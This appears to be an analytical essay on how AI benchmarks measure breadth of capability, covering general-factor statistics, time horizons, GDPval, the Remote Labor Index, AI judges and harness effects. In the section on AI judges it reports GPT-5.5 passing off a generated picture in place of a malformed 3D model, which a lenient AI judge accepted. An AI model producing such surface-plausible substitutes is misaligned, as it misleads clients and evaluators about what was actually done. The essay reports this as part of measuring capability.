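Suppose twelve tests measure twelve unrelated skills. Developers work on all of them, so the average score on each test rises by 10 points a year, and individual models differ from that average by about 5 points, independently on each test. Among models released evenly over three years, any two tests will correlate at 0.75 and a single factor will explain 77% of the variation, even though the skills are unrelated. Among models released within one year, these figures fall to 0.25 and 31%. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own correlations, since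 models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Comparing only models from the same period reduces this problem. When Krakauer made this comparison with four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when companies began selling models trained to reason at length. He reads this as growing specialisation. But the later group has only four models, so some weighted sum of their scores must explain at least a third of the variation, whatever the scores are. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor. Other studies disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one.

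Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI takes the distinct profile of the Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data as somewhat better evidence.

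In either world, customers get one tool for many purposes, which counts against the claim that progress must consist of separate tools. The difference matters for work that nobody has yet trained a model to do. In a deep world, the next general improvement should help with that work too. In a contingent world, someone has to pay for each part of it, and many small, unprofitable tasks could remain undone for years while the best models kept improving. Epoch AI suggests testing which world we are in with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what its training data contain.

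### Time horizons in other fields

A general factor ranks models, but it doesn't measure how far any of them is from doing a particular kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated this distance for several fields, using nine existing benchmarks for which METR could find or estimate how long the tasks take people.

| Kind of task | Time horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
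|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured by another method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. If the horizon doubles every four months, this puts it almost two years behind, which matches METR's estimate of the lag in computer use. A lag of this kind, like a constant penalty for messy work, delays coverage but leaves no permanent tail of uncovered tasks.

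Slower growth has a much larger effect. Over five years, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold. If much of the economy resembles driving more than software, models could finish nearly all programming work while hardly changing other work. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but when the doubling time is long, models can still remain unable to do much of the work for decades.

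Most of these estimates are rough. For some benchmarks METR had only a model's overall score, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own software tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. The choice of fields matters more than this imprecision, because developers build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to run and score, which are also the easiest to train on. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing. AI is even further behind on physical work, and METR (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

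In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, 76% of the tasks that people find hard are also hard for AI agents, but so are 44% of the tasks that people find easy. Agents can fail at the easy ones because they misread the screen or can't keep up with a program that reacts to them. In METR's data on videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and still 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

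Human time predicts model failure better on questions that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) found that each doubling of human time typically multiplies a model's odds of failure by about 2.8. The time horizon on these questions doubled every 373 days, about half as fast as on METR's tasks. Because the models also couldn't write out their reasoning, this gap can't be attributed to the difference in field alone, but growth rates also seemed to vary between subjects.

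### Office tasks and whole freelance projects

GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, covers a much wider range of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those they classed as mainly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then built tasks from their own work. A task might be to produce a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide presentation, and it usually comes with the files needed. Other professionals in the same field compared the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

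In OpenAI's updated results, the best model's work won or tied about 74% of these comparisons. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie slightly more than half of the comparisons between them, so 74% means that the judges usually preferred the model's document to an expert's. The figure doesn't measure how much of the work the model can do, or how bad its documents were in the other 26% of comparisons. The occupations also include social workers and supervisors of police, for whom producing documents is only a small part of the job.

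Scores on the Remote Labor Index are far lower. The index consists of projects that clients bought from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects worth a total of $144,000. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and count a project as automated if what Scale Labs calls a "reasonable client" would consider the AI's version at least as good.

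The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in 2025. About eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% (38 of 240). These percentages could be quite different if projects were weighted by cost, because the average project cost $600, three times the median.

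The length of the work doesn't seem to explain the gap between 74% and 15.8%. The freelance projects were generally longer, with half taking more than 11.5 hours, while only a quarter of GDPval's tasks took more than eight. But within the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer, and perhaps slightly better, so the Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate time horizons from the index. Models couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

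A more likely explanation is that a freelance project combines several kinds of work, and the client needs all of them to be right. One architecture project requires an accurate floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The pictures are no use to the client if the floor plan is wrong. Suppose a project has ten parts and the model's success on each is independent of the others. If it gets each part right 70% of the time, it completes 3% of projects. At 83%, it completes 16%, and at 91.5%, it completes 41%. Steady improvement on the parts could therefore look like no progress for years and then a sudden advance when measured by completed projects.

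This calculation can't be the whole explanation, because longer projects should have more parts and therefore succeed less often. The kind of work also matters. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design, video or music software, while most GDPval tasks end in a document, which language models are better at producing.

As the completion rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% over eight months, the ratio of completed to uncompleted projects grew about sevenfold. If the ratio kept growing at that pace, the best agent would complete half of the projects after another seven months and 90% after about fifteen. This extrapolation is very rough because it starts from about six successful projects and the evaluators improved the agents' tools along the way. Each agent could use more than 30 professional applications and work for up to 24 hours, and a separate "critic" agent reviewed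 its work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two models.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models were near their limit in mid-2026. The best model still could not complete about 84% of the projects, and these were spread across short and long work, so task length does not explain the long tail of difficulty. The coverage formula, which assumes that each doubling of the time horizon clears a fixed share of the remaining tasks, is therefore little help in forecasting when a model will complete them. Some probably require a skill that models lack, such as hearing music accurately, which longer time horizons in software won't provide.

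In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go with real usefulness. But they warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do whole jobs. A model that could complete every project in the index might still be unable to run a freelance architect's business, which also involves finding clients, working out what they want and dealing with their changes of mind.

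### Research work and the trouble with AI judges

Anthropic divided its own AI research and development into 378 categories of task and reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The increase suggests that Claude's role had spread quickly, but an overall share doesn't show how broadly. Claude could have led a quarter of the work in every category, or all of it in a few large categories and none elsewhere. The difference matters a great deal for the question of a long tail.

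Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, and the Remote Labor Index gives some reason to worry about this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened each deliverable in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers had adjusted the judge so that its decisions matched people's on earlier models' work, but it was much too lenient on newer models' work.

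| Model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In the bathroom project, for instance, GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead. A judge can notice this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which requires the same skill at operating software that the working agents lack.

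The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but exaggerated their improvement. From the earlier models to Opus 4.8, success rose about sixfold by the AI judge's scores but 2.5-fold by the human scores. If Anthropic's index has a similar error, which grows as models get better at producing plausible work, it overstates the trend as well as the level. But rating who led a piece of research is a different task from judging a 3D model, so the error in Anthropic's index could be much smaller, or could go the other way.

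Experts who know the problem can also rate research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from papers that were not yet public, so the models could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both resulting studies. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

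These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work in a laboratory, mostly tasks with a clear goal, and still be unable to produce a study that experts would accept. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, but they suggest that the work left for people is deciding what to investigate and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, not simply the longest tasks.

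A public list of research tasks would make it easier to check such claims. Epoch AI has drafted one with over sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Its researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and call the list a first attempt. If other companies rated their work on the same list, outsiders could see whether the same tasks always scored low.

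### Where specialised systems still do better

Epoch AI's two worlds both have precedents. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go. Developers trained language models only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet these models overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

Competition mathematics is a more recent case of a general model replacing purpose-built systems. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two such systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025, a version of its general model Gemini reached gold-medal standard working directly from the problems in English. Google had given it extra training in mathematics, so it was a general system with specialised preparation, as one would expect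 in the contingent world.

Coding has moved in the same direction. OpenAI has sold versions of its models built for programming, such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But by September 2026, two general models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, shared first place in the coding-agent ranking of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Each ran inside its developer's coding software.

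Purpose-built systems still outperform general-purpose ones on tasks whose inputs are neither text nor ordinary images. Since 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has used an AI model trained on decades of weather records alongside its older physical simulation. Biologists predict the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold and similar networks trained on known structures. Stockfish keeps its lead at chess by examining millions of positions a second. These tasks are all valuable and have plenty of suitable data or exact rules, so they are not the obscure tasks that people usually imagine in a long tail.

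These cases support a limited version of Hanson's view. General models have not made specialised tools unnecessary, and may never where a dedicated program is faster or more accurate. But a general model can run such programs. The agents in the Remote Labor Index, for example, could use Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. A few lists of winners can't show what share of the total value comes from each kind of system.

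### The same model with different software around it

The examples of coding software and critic agents raise the question of what counts as one system. A language model needs other software to give it tasks, store its earlier work and carry out its actions. Developers call this software a harness or scaffold, and it can greatly change the results.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an agent has to find out by experiment what its actions do and what the goal is. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that every leading system scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with an adapter designed for OpenAI's models.

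The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. Software has to call the model repeatedly during a long game, and the model needs access to what it worked out about the rules several moves earlier. The model's standard score fell short by more than a third of the benchmark, and nearly all of that shortfall disappeared without any change to the model itself. Anyone who saw only the standard score might have concluded that this part of the benchmark was beyond the model's ability.

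The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it gives each model the same help. The higher score is more relevant for estimating how much work a model could do for a customer, as long as the customer can get the same software. Measurements with one fixed harness can understate progress, while those that keep changing the harness, as the Remote Labor Index did, combine progress in models with progress in the software around them.

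ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. The benchmark's designers had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even in games it solved, so the score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people. When a model fails to understand a game, the failure gives little sign of how close it is to success, so better software or a slightly better model could suddenly turn that failure into a success.

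ARC-AGI-3 also comes close to the unusual test that Epoch AI wanted, since its games are meant to be new to the models. The rise from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months is some evidence for broad ability. But once a benchmark is public, developers can train on similar games, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from that. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and people can solve all of them. A freelance client, by contrast, may not know what he wants until he sees a draft, and the agent can't find out whether he is satisfied by experimenting with the software.
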